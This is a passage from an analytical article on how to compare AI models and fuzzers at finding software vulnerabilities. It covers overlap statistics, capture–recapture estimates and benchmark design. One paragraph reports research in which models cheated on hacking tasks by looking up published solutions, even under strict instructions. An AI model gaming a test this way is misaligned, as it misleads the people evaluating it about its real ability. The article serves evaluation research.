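| All reports | 316 | 441 | Big Sleep, 1.4 times |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 | Fuzzilli, 1.9 times |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 | Big Sleep, 1.2 times |

Big Sleep reported many problems, especially at first, with V8's configuration and with how its parts fit together. In one case, the mechanism that blocks unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. Groß considers these legitimate bugs with little effect on real-world security. Counting only the reports labelled as vulnerabilities removes most of these bugs and puts Fuzzilli far ahead.

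That lead disappears once duplicates and unactionable reports are removed, but these are surprisingly hard to identify. On 11 May, ClusterFuzz filed a report from Fuzzilli and assigned it to an engineer. ClusterFuzz closed it later that day because the test no longer caused a crash, and nobody ever marked the report as a duplicate. Groß thinks it most likely duplicated another report. ClusterFuzz recognises duplicates by a signature derived from the functions running at the time of the crash, and the two reports' signatures differed slightly. When a developer fixed the flaw under the other report, this test stopped causing a crash too.

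Groß therefore counts a report as actionable only if nobody has marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and at least one fix refers to it. About 21% of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities meet these conditions, compared with 47% of Big Sleep's. But if both tools find a flaw and the fix mentions only the first report, the second tool gets no credit for a genuine discovery.

Google owns both tools, and Groß is the first author of *FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the fuzzer, so any personal bias would presumably favour the fuzzer, which came second. A more serious limitation is that nobody matched the search effort, so the final count of 45 to 37 compares the two tools as Google runs them. Groß declined to compare costs because Google has worked on making ClusterFuzz efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep.

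### Two figures for overlap

Overlap is the share of the vulnerabilities found by more than one tool. Groß gives two figures for it, 25% and roughly 60%.

The 25% comes from the bug tracker and describes the bugs that the two tools reported in those six months. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that if Fuzzilli reports a flaw within hours and a developer fixes it promptly, Big Sleep can no longer find it. Unrecognised duplicates, like the one in May, would also make a shared flaw look like two separate ones.

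Groß's team therefore ran dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that both tools can find roughly 60% of them. Which tool finds a flaw first doesn't affect this estimate, but the estimate could be too high for other reasons. Somebody had already found all of these flaws, so they may be easier to find than average. Big Sleep's language model may have learned about some of them from published fixes, and Fuzzilli's developers may have improved it after seeing flaws it had missed.

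If overlap is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities, the 37 and 45 finds divide like this:

| Overlap | Only Fuzzilli | Both | Only Big Sleep | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21 | 16 | 29 | 66 |
| 60% | 6 | 31 | 14 | 51 |

The second row is hypothetical, because the 60% comes from a different set of flaws, but it shows how much the overlap matters. For a team that already uses Big Sleep, adding Fuzzilli would raise the number of finds by 47% in the first row and only 13% in the second.

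Vulnerabilities that both tools found don't help decide which tool is better. In the first row, one tool found 29 that the other missed, and the other found 21. Two equally good tools would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so Groß is right to call the result roughly a tie. Groß still recommends using both, since either overlap figure leaves a substantial number of flaws that only one of them can find.

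### Three models and three lists

Echo compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model used the same harness to search the same versions of three popular open-source projects, two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. Echo hasn't named the projects because it is still disclosing the flaws to their maintainers.

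The models first raised 446 candidates. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo then removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach. That left 121 distinct issues:

| Found by | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 83% |
| Two models | 20 | 17% |
| All three models | 1 | 1% |

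The tools' findings overlapped in 21 of 121 cases, or 17%. Mythos had the most findings that passed validation, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one project, and GLM-5.3 found valid issues that the others missed.

Echo has a commercial interest in this result, because low overlap between models is a strong argument for buying Echo Frontier, its product that searches for vulnerabilities with several models. *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026) is Echo's own press release and ends by promoting the product.

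The 121 issues are also not confirmed vulnerabilities, because no maintainer's verdict on them is public. Echo tried to exploit only the 55 that the models had rated high or critical. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that 31 kept their rating, 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 didn't work at all. According to the press release, only 26% of findings held up as high or critical, but this figure divides the 31 by all 121 issues, including those that no model had rated that highly. Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, told Smith that 31 out of 55, or 56%, is the fairer measure.

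GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits for these tests. Echo itself reports that GLM-5.3 was the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit, so some of the 13 failures may be real flaws that it could not exploit.

One flaw helps explain why the lists differ so much. The JavaScript package adds files to archives, and 512 bytes of bad input can crash a service that uses it. Almost everywhere, the package responds to such input with only a warning, but in one place the error bypasses the application's own error handling and stops the whole program. Only Mythos found this. According to Saggie, GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol examined it but was looking for a different kind of attack. In the four-factor formula, GLM-5.3's miss falls under the share of the code searched and GPT-5.6 Sol's under detection probability. Either model might have found the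 flaw if it had started somewhere else.

### Would one model disagree with itself as much?

Echo ran each model only once per project, so its data can't separate differences between models from differences between runs. To see how serious this is, imagine three independent runs of a single model. The code contains N issues, and each run has the same probability p of finding any one of them. The expected numbers are then:

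**found by exactly one run = N × 3p(1 − p)²**

**found by exactly two runs = N × 3p²(1 − p)**

**found by all three runs = N × p³**

Suppose there are 288 issues to find, and each of three independent runs has a one-in-six chance of finding any given issue. On average, 100 issues would turn up in exactly one run, 20 in exactly two, and 1.3 in all three. Echo's figures were 100, 20 and 1.

So one model run three times could have produced the same pattern as Echo's three models. A low detection probability is enough to explain the headline result, almost no agreement between leading models, so that result is not evidence that the models have different abilities. The match doesn't prove that the models are interchangeable, though, because N and p were chosen to fit the first two figures. Only the third figure tests the explanation, and a count of one is a weak test.

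Repeated runs of the same tool can find different bugs. Cloudflare found that a single run of an early AI bug-finding tool caught only about half of the bugs that several runs caught together, and mostly the simpler ones. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which the security company Aikido gave ten models three attempts each at 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Most models found substantially more of them when the three attempts were pooled.

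Cloudflare's figure allows a rough comparison with Echo's. If two runs each find a share p of the same pool independently, their overlap is:

**overlap = p / (2 − p)**

If Cloudflare's pooled runs found nearly everything the tool could find, a single run has about a 50% chance of finding any given bug, and two runs would share about a third of their combined findings. Echo's three lists contain 143 entries in total, or about 48 per model, and each pair of models shares about eight on average, an overlap of only 9%. Two different models may therefore disagree more than two runs of the same model do. However, the two companies searched different code with different tools, and Echo's lists probably contain more false positives than a list of checked bugs would.

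Running all three models twice more would have settled the matter for Echo's projects. Echo reports that the first round cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3, so two more rounds would have cost about $710. Echo could have run GLM-5.3 thirteen times for the price of one Mythos run. The answer also matters to Echo's customers. Saggie concludes that a second model will very likely find bugs that the first one missed, but a second run of the first model might do the same.

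Models that search the same code can report similar numbers of findings even when the findings differ. The security firm SRLabs ran a small model on a laptop to search a financial app and a voting app. The small model reported about as many findings as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, including some that neither of those models did.

### Estimating what every tool missed

Overlap can also help estimate the size of the pool. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Software engineers have long used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected the same program. Good–Turing estimation instead gives the chance that another run of the same method will find something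 new.

For vulnerabilities, suppose that one tool finds n₁ flaws, a second tool finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. The second tool has found m/n₁ of the first tool's flaws. If it is just as likely to find the flaws that the first tool missed, then m/n₁ is also its detection probability for the whole pool. Dividing n₂ by this probability gives:

**estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m**

In V8, n₁ is 37 and n₂ is 45. An overlap of 25% of all distinct vulnerabilities means that both tools found about 16.4 of the same ones, so the estimated total is 37 × 45 / 16.4 ≈ 102. The tools found about 66 of these and missed about 36. With an overlap of 60%, the estimated total is 54, and the tools missed only about three, a twelfth as many.

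The summary of Groß's study gives both percentages without a denominator. Some researchers express overlap as a share of one tool's finds, which would make the totals even higher:

| What the overlap is a share of | Total if it is 25% | Total if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct vulnerabilities | 102 | 54 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | 148 | 62 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 180 | 75 |

Even if every assumption held, chance alone would give the estimate of 102 a margin of error of about 28 in either direction. The estimate also covers only vulnerabilities in code that was new during those six months, so it doesn't indicate how many remain in the rest of V8.

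The same calculation gives each tool's detection probability. With 16.4 shared vulnerabilities, Big Sleep detected 44% of the pool and Fuzzilli 36%. With an overlap of 60%, the figures rise to 83% and 68%. The ratio is 1.2 in both cases because it equals the ratio of the raw counts, 45 for Big Sleep and 37 for Fuzzilli. When two tools search the same code and the same people judge the results, the raw counts are therefore a fair comparison of how much each tool detects. Capture–recapture is needed only to estimate how much both missed.

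### Which way the estimate errs

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, so that a flaw's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. In practice, some flaws are easier than others for every tool, and some tools specialise. These two problems have opposite effects. Suppose that a codebase has 100 vulnerabilities, and that two tools find 45 each:

| Detection probabilities | Expected number shared | Estimated total |
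|---|---|---|
| Both tools detect 45% of all flaws | 20.25 | 100 |
| Both detect 80% of 50 easy flaws and 10% of 50 hard ones | 32.5 | 62 |
| One detects 80% of 50 memory errors and 10% of 50 logic errors, the other the reverse | 8 | 253 |

In the second row, both tools find mostly the easy flaws. Their lists overlap so much that the search looks almost complete, though most of the hard flaws have not been found. In the third row, the tools rarely find the same flaws, so the estimate is two and a half times too high.

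The second row probably better describes two similar language models, which are likely to detect the same flaws most easily. Repeating a search with one tool is the extreme case. Snyk, which sells code-scanning software, reports that its scanner Snyk Code gave identical findings in every run of a benchmark. If two such runs each find 30 flaws, all 30 are shared, and the formula estimates a total of 30. That would imply no flaws were left, however many the scanner had missed.

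Using a fuzzer and a language model together is more like the third row, because logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out. The effect may be smaller in V8, because Big Sleep has to write a test for each bug, which favours the kinds of flaw that Fuzzilli can also demonstrate.

False positives usually make the estimate too high, because they lengthen the lists without adding matches. If two tools each find 40 real flaws and share 20, the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 20 = 80. If each list also contains 20 false positives that the other lacks, the estimate rises to 60 × 60 / 20 = 180. But if both lists contain the same 20 false positives, there are 40 matches and the estimate is 90.

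Echo's test suggests that models make the same mistakes. All three models had flagged the same eight candidates, and the filtering removed seven of them. Eight cases are too few to estimate the share reliably, but agreement between models is clearly a poor substitute for checking.

Unfiltered false positives could also distort any estimate for Echo's three projects. The value of 288 that matched Echo's results is a capture–recapture estimate for three searches instead of two. It relies on the principle, which Böhme borrowed from ecology, that the rarest finds are the best guide to what nobody has found. But most false positives are probably single finds, the issues that only one model found. Echo tested 55 of the 121 issues, and 13 didn't work. If the other 66 failed at the same rate, about 29 of the 121 would be false. Removing 29 single finds would lower the estimated total from 288 to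 177, and the estimated number of issues that all three models missed from 167 to 85.

Missed duplicates also raise the estimate. If five more of V8's vulnerabilities were on both lists but nobody had noticed, counting them correctly would lower the estimated total from 102 to 78, and the number that both tools missed from 36 to 17. The opposite mistake, treating two different flaws as one because they crash in the same place, makes the estimate too low.

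Finally, the pool of bugs has to stay the same for both searches. If maintainers fix the bugs the first tool found before the second tool starts, the second tool can't recapture them. This is why the method can't work for curl in August, when AISLE found six vulnerabilities after Mythos had found none. The number of shared finds was bound to be zero, and the formula divides by that number.

In V8, quick fixes, missed duplicates and the differences between a fuzzer and a language model are all reasons to think 102 is too high. Flaws that are hard for both tools to find could make it too low instead, and neither list can show how many there are. The experiments behind the 60% figure avoided the problem of quick fixes but used only already known flaws, so an estimate of just three missed vulnerabilities is probably too low.

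## What would a fair test of model quality look like?

The Firefox and curl scans used almost the same model on different code, so they can't show whether that model is better than another.

A ranking needs several models that search the same code. The organisers should freeze the version of each codebase so that fixes don't affect later searches. They should give every model the same budget and repeat each search several times. The people who judge the reports should not know which model wrote them. The scans in spring 2026 didn't meet this condition either, because Mozilla judged its own search and curl's security team knew that the report it received came from Mythos Preview.

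### A model of the counts

The four-factor formula multiplies its terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to fit to data from many searches:

**log(expected finds) = log(lines searched) + codebase effect + model effect + effort term**

The first term accounts for the amount of code. The codebase effect describes how many flaws a standard search finds per line of that code. The model effect describes how many more or fewer flaws a model finds than the standard search on any code. With natural logarithms, a model effect of 0.69 means the model finds twice as many, because log 2 ≈ 0.69. The effort term covers repeated runs and computing time. A simple version is γ × log(budget), where a γ below 1 represents diminishing returns. If γ is 0.5, a model needs four times the budget to find twice as many flaws.

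Age, fuzzing, earlier audits, programming language and the maintainers' rules are the same for every model that searches the same version of a program. The codebase effect includes them all, so they cancel out when we compare two models on that program and we don't have to measure them. It also includes the errors in density that arise when the number of flaws doesn't grow in proportion to the program's size.

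The Firefox and curl counts came from the same model, so the model effect cancels out when they are compared. Firefox's count was 271 and curl's was 1, and the natural logarithms of these are 5.60 and 0. Firefox is about 112 times as large as curl, which accounts for 4.72 of the difference if both searches covered all the code. The remaining 0.88 corresponds to the 2.4-fold difference in density, which is a mixture of codebase effect and effort.

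Suppose Mythos Preview had searched only Firefox and a rival had searched only curl. The model effects would no longer cancel, but nobody could estimate them. If Firefox had ten times as many flaws per line as we thought and Mythos Preview were ten times worse than we thought, the expected counts would be the same. To separate the two explanations, we need models that have searched the same codebase. Not every model has to search every program, though. If models A and B search one codebase, and B and C search another, we can compare A and C through B.

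Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, ran five models on the same 11 programs for 12 hours per program. Each search started from the test inputs that a fuzzer had collected in 72 hours, so the easy parts of the code were already covered. The confirmed bugs were:

| Program | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | GLM-5.2 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickJS | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
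| HarfBuzz | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CPython | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SQLite | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| libpcap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| libpng | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Every model spent the same time on every program, so the totals are a fair basis for a ranking, but they are too small to make it reliable. Two equally good models would differ by at least as much as the first two did, 7 to 5, about three-quarters of the time. A gap of 7 to 0 would arise by chance only 1.6% of the time, but even that is weaker evidence when it is the largest gap among ten pairs. The five programs in which no model found a bug contribute nothing to the ranking.

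A test therefore needs many flaws. If finds are independent, the test needs about 25 finds from the weaker model and 50 from the stronger one to have an 80% chance of recognising a model that is twice as good. If the stronger model is only 1.5 times as good, the test needs about 80 finds from the weaker model and 120 from the stronger one.

The count model also assumes that a better AI model is better by the same factor in every program. In SQLite, GLM-5.2 found two bugs and the overall leader found none. These numbers are tiny, but tools that specialise in different kinds of flaw would produce the same pattern on a larger scale. A single model effect is then only an average over the programs the organisers happened to choose, so they should also publish the result for each program.

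### How the weaker model can have the larger total

Suppose that model B finds twice as many flaws per line as model A in any code. Each model searches a million lines, once, but A's operators concentrate on a neglected codebase and B's on a well-tested one:

| | Neglected codebase | Well-tested codebase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines searched by A | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flaws found by A | 90 | 1 | 91 |
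| Lines searched by B | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flaws found by B | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| A's finds per 100,000 lines | 10 | 1 | 9.1 |
| B's finds per 100,000 lines | 20 | 2 | 3.8 |

Model A's total is more than twice B's, although B finds twice as many flaws per line in each codebase. This is Simpson's paradox. Dividing the totals by lines of code doesn't correct the comparison, because both models searched the same number of lines. If each model had searched 500,000 lines of each codebase, A would have found 55 flaws and B would have found 110.

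AI companies choose their own targets, which could easily skew their bug counts. A company that scans a thousand neglected projects will report more bugs than one that spends the same money on browsers and operating systems.

### Equal budgets, but of what?

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, found that the order of the models depends on how one defines an equal budget. Each of their tasks gives an AI agent the code of a real project with at least one known flaw, but no description of the flaw. The agent has to find a vulnerability, produce an input that crashes the program, and write a fix that passes the project's own tests. On the first 615 tasks, the success rates were:

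| Limit per task | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| $5 | 11.0% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| $10 | 19.2% | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| 30 minutes | 13.9% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 90 minutes | 34.1% | 20.7% | 22.6% |

Opus 4.5 ranks last of the three models at every price and first at both time limits. It was the most expensive model per token, and more than half of its runs hit the $10 limit. The time comparison is uneven, because the researchers removed the cost limit only for Opus 4.5.

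Doubling the budget from $5 to $10 raised the success rate of Opus 4.5 by 75% but that of Gemini 3 Pro by only 30%. In the count model, γ would be about 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so no single budget gives the true ranking. The results should therefore show success rate across the whole range of budgets. A project with a fixed budget can then check the results at that budget, while someone worried about well-funded attackers can look at the highest budgets. Prices are also a commercial decision, so if Anthropic halved its prices, its model would do better at $10 per task without having changed.

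The harness can matter even more than the budget. In one part of *SWE-Test*, a model has to construct an input that makes a program take a particular path through its code. Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in 35.0% of these tasks with Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness, 16.7% with Kimi Code, its maker's own harness, and 3.7% with Terminus 2, a general-purpose one. Raising the reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, lifted GLM-5.1 from 25.0% to 38.3%. Even if every model gets the same harness and settings, the choice may favour one of them, so it would be better to run each model in at least two harnesses and publish all the results.

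Refusals can distort a comparison too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary version, completed 1.5%. A test that counts refusals as failures would mostly measure OpenAI's policy. The problem is probably smaller for plain bug-finding, because these requests were for attack techniques and GPT-5.6 Sol did find bugs when Echo tested it. Organisers should still report refusals separately.

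In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a vendor's test on small JavaScript projects, nearly half of the reports made only by language models appeared in just one of five identical scans, so single scans are a poor basis for a ranking. Repeating scans doesn't solve everything, however, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. *CyberGym-E2E* reports that an agent that fails a task once overwhelmingly fails it again for this reason. Giving Opus 4.5 a summary of its failed attempt and an explanation of what went wrong raised its success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. A test should therefore state whether later runs receive feedback from earlier ones.

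### Tests with known answers

A search of ordinary code can show which of two models finds more flaws, but not how many both miss. To measure that, testers need a list of flaws known to be in the code. They can then calculate recall, the share of the listed flaws that a model finds, as an estimate of its detection probability.

The best-known list is *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 projects, nearly all of them written in C or C++. The test has four levels. At Level 0, the agent receives only the code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, which typically includes its type, cause and approximate location. Level 2 adds a record of the crash, and Level 3 adds the fix. To succeed, the agent must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

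According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an article by the security company depthfirst, companies mostly publish Level 1 scores, which measure how well a model can reproduce a flaw that someone has already described to it. That skill is useful for checking reports, but the scores don't measure how well a model decides where to look, which is a large part of the work in a codebase like Firefox.

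Level 1 scores are also close to their ceiling. The best single model scored 17.9% at the launch in June 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026. *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the security company TrendAI had reached 97% with its own system by August. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so scores above 95% may partly reflect luck or tuning for this test. depthfirst, which competes in the same market, warns that even the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect such tuning.

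Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections to CyberGym in *SEC-bench Pro*. Its descriptions can name the faulty function, and its grading rule can reject a correct answer if the official fix was incomplete. Their own test is still one of reproduction, using 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. A language model judges whether an agent has demonstrated the right flaw. The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness, solved 58%, while the open model GLM-5 solved 13 of the 344.

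CyberGym-E2E comes much closer to testing discovery because the agent gets no description of the vulnerability, but its list of known flaws is a weak answer key. GPT-5.4 found and fixed a vulnerability in 65.9% of the 920 tasks in the enlarged set, but its fix resolved the listed flaw in only 22.2% of all tasks. In most of the other successes, it had presumably found a different flaw. Accepting only fixes for the listed flaw would have rejected two-thirds of the successes.

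Other tests have the same problem. *Revelio* (2026) describes a search system that found 175 vulnerabilities in 100 of CyberGym's codebases, each with one listed flaw, so at least 75 of its finds were unlisted. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), two general-purpose agents found about 60% of the known C and C++ flaws (131 of 220 chances), but only 32% of their reports were counted as correct (131 of 407). The same 131 appears in both fractions, so the graders apparently counted every report of an unlisted flaw as false. If so, 32% is a lower limit on precision, because some of the other 276 reports may describe real flaws.

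A list of known bugs works well for measuring what a model misses, but it is a poor way to measure false alarms, so someone has to separately assess any reports that don't match the list.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test doesn't need a list of known bugs, because it grades the worst crash a model causes, whichever flaw is responsible. It is one of the fairer comparisons available, but it can't measure recall, and it gives an easily caused crash as much credit as an equally severe one that nobody else could find. In June 2026, Epoch AI considered it perhaps the closest thing to an unsaturated test of discovery, but the test is private, so outsiders can't repeat it.

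| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Level 1 | Code and a description of the flaw | A crash that the official fix prevents | 97%, TrendAI's system |
| SEC-bench Pro | Code and a task based on a known flaw | A demonstration of that flaw | 58%, GPT-5.5 |
| CyberGym-E2E | Code only | A crash and a working fix | 65.9%, GPT-5.4 |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, later version | Code and an entry point | Any crash | 76.7%, Mythos Preview |

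### Did the model already know the answer?

Most lists of real flaws come from public records, so a model may remember a flaw from its training instead of finding it. Anthropic worried about this in its first tests on Firefox, and Carlini and colleagues give it as a main reason for judging Mythos Preview by previously unknown flaws.

A fair test should check whether a model is relying on memory, by comparing its results on flaws that became public before its training data ended with its results on flaws that became public afterwards. In CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.5 solved 19.4% of the older tasks and 18.8% of the newer ones, so memory seems to have helped it very little. GPT-5.2 solved 21.7% of the older tasks and 13.0% of the newer ones. CyberGym-E2E correctly describes this difference as statistically insignificant, but a drop of two-fifths is still a concern. The test probably had too few recent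 flaws to show whether memory helped GPT-5.2.

A model can also look up the answer during the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at a set of hacking tasks. When no rule forbade it, models cheated in 37.1% of their successes, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. Not counting those successes lowers the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Strict instructions reduced cheating but didn't end it. For a test of vulnerability finding, the safest remedy is to cut off internet access and read the records of successful runs.

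Testing models on flaws published after their training data ends keeps them from relying on memory, but only until newer models train on those flaws. *Antiproof* (2026) uses 20 flaws that attackers had exploited and that became public in 2025 and 2026, after the training data of some of the tested models ended. The other models may have seen some of these flaws in training. The list is also small, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

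Private tests stay useful for longer than public ones. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* describes 100 private web services that models attack without seeing the source code. On 25 November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, had solved only 22 of them, so this test is far from saturated. Two others had solved 21, which is effectively the same. But outsiders have to trust the operator's choice of tasks. The operator also sells similar exercises for training AI, so it has to keep those strictly separate from the test.

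### Planted flaws

Organisers can also create flaws that have never been public. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this for its AI Cyber Challenge, which Team Atlanta won. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source projects, and each team's system searched the same code. The organisers therefore had a complete list of the planted flaws, and no system could find them by recalling old reports.

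Lbath and colleagues nevertheless treat these results as benchmark evidence, separate from evidence about real software. Somebody must be able to trigger a planted flaw, and a judge must be able to confirm it. Years of fuzzing and review have missed the natural flaws left in a mature project, so those flaws are probably stranger and harder to find. A planted flaw may also stand out because the public version of the same file doesn't contain it.

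Magma, an older benchmark for fuzzers, uses natural bugs but still has a known list of them. It puts real bugs from the past back into newer versions of the programs and adds checks that record when a fuzzer reaches or triggers each one. This worked well for fuzzers, which were not trained on bug reports, but language models may have been trained on the reports for all of these bugs.

The number of planted flaws matters as well. Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, had a language model insert one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities into ordinary source files, and then asked five models to list every type of vulnerability present. For files in C, recall fell sharply:

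| Flaws in the file | Recall of Llama-3.3-70B | Flaws found per file | Recall of GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 0.9 | 89.9% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 1.9 | 52.7% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 2.7 | 39.7% |
| 9 | 46.4% | 4.2 | 29.6% |

Llama-3.3-70B found only about 4.4 times as many flaws when there were nine times as many to find. If current models behave the same way, raw counts understate how much worse a bad codebase is than a good one. Tests with one flaw per file can also hide differences between models. In the table, GPT-4o-mini is less than five points behind with one flaw and almost 17 points behind with nine.

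These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and a harness that returns to each file several times might remove much of the effect. Python was an exception, with Llama-3.3-70B's recall rising from 51.1% with one flaw to 59.4% with nine. The paper's Python figures for another model, Mistral, are identical to its C figures in every digit, which looks like a copying error. The models also raised hardly any false alarms in most of these tests, which is very unlike a search of a real project. The result is a good reason to vary the number of flaws planted in a test, but not a reliable correction for the counts from 2026.

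### Old versions and new code

An old version of a project contains natural flaws that people have since found. Organisers can have each model search that version, then check which of those flaws it lists. curl would be an excellent candidate. By mid-November, it had 52 vulnerabilities published or awaiting publication since its June release, version 8.21.0. Some of these will be in code added later, but the rest form a list that curl's maintainers have already judged. No model whose training data ended before July could have read about them.

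The list would still probably favour systems that search the way AISLE's does, because AISLE found a large share of those flaws. It also leaves out flaws nobody has found yet, and it quickly becomes less reliable as a test, since each new model may have been trained on more of the advisories.

The alternative is to scan only code written after training ended for every model being compared. Neither the code nor its flaws can be in any model's training data, and all of the code has had equally little testing. Google's comparison in V8 used new code this way. Such a test can rank models, but it can't show how much they miss, because there is no complete list of the flaws. New code also contains more of the easy mistakes that a first search removes, so a model that does well on it might not be the best one for a codebase as thoroughly searched as curl.

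Open-ended tests on current software have the same strengths and limits. The CyberGym website reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched the latest code of the same 431 projects with the same harness. GPT-4.1 found seven previously unknown vulnerabilities and GPT-5 found 22, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two newer OpenAI models on 226 tasks that involve attacking real systems with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is strong evidence of progress, although some tasks allow known vulnerabilities and all require carrying out an attack as well as finding a vulnerability. The difficulty ratings seem less reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones.

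A combination of the two approaches would be better than either. The organisers would freeze a version of the code today and have every model search it without internet access. They would send the findings to the maintainers at once and keep a sealed copy of each model's list. A year later, they would score the lists against every vulnerability anyone had confirmed in that version by then. The models could not have known the answers, the flaws would be natural, and the score would reflect what each model missed. The main drawback is that most of the models would be out of date by the time the results came out.

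### A reporting checklist

The minimum figures Pesoli and colleagues ask for describe the yield of a search. Comparing models also requires the other terms of the count model, above all effort. Companies can publish effort figures if they choose to. For example, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 Linux vulnerabilities from a single run that cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges for its models.

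Most of the entries about effort are missing for Firefox and curl. Mozilla and the person who ran the curl scan could probably fill in many of them from their own records, but someone would have to run a new search to get a second model's result on the same code.

| Entry | Needed for | Firefox 150 | curl, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code version | Repeating the search | Code from before the April release | Code from early May |
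| Lines searched | First term | Not published | About 64,000 read closely, pattern searches elsewhere |
| Earlier searches | Codebase effect | Years of fuzzing, a few months of AI | Years of fuzzing, eight to ten months of AI |
| Rules for acceptance | Codebase effect | Published | Published |
| Model version | Model effect | An early Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview as available in May |
| Harness | Effort term | Described in outline | Described in the review log |
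| Number of runs | Effort term | Not published | Not published |
| Computing cost | Effort term | Not published | Not published |
| People's time | Effort term | Over 100 contributors, hours not published | "Some hours" for the assessment |
| Candidates | Confirmation rate | Not published | 5 |
| Accepted, by severity | Total | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low | 1 low |
| Blind assessment | Fair judgement | No | No |
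| Second model, same code and budget | Ranking | None published | None published |
| Flaws others found later in that version | Recall | Not published | Perhaps 35, a rough estimate |
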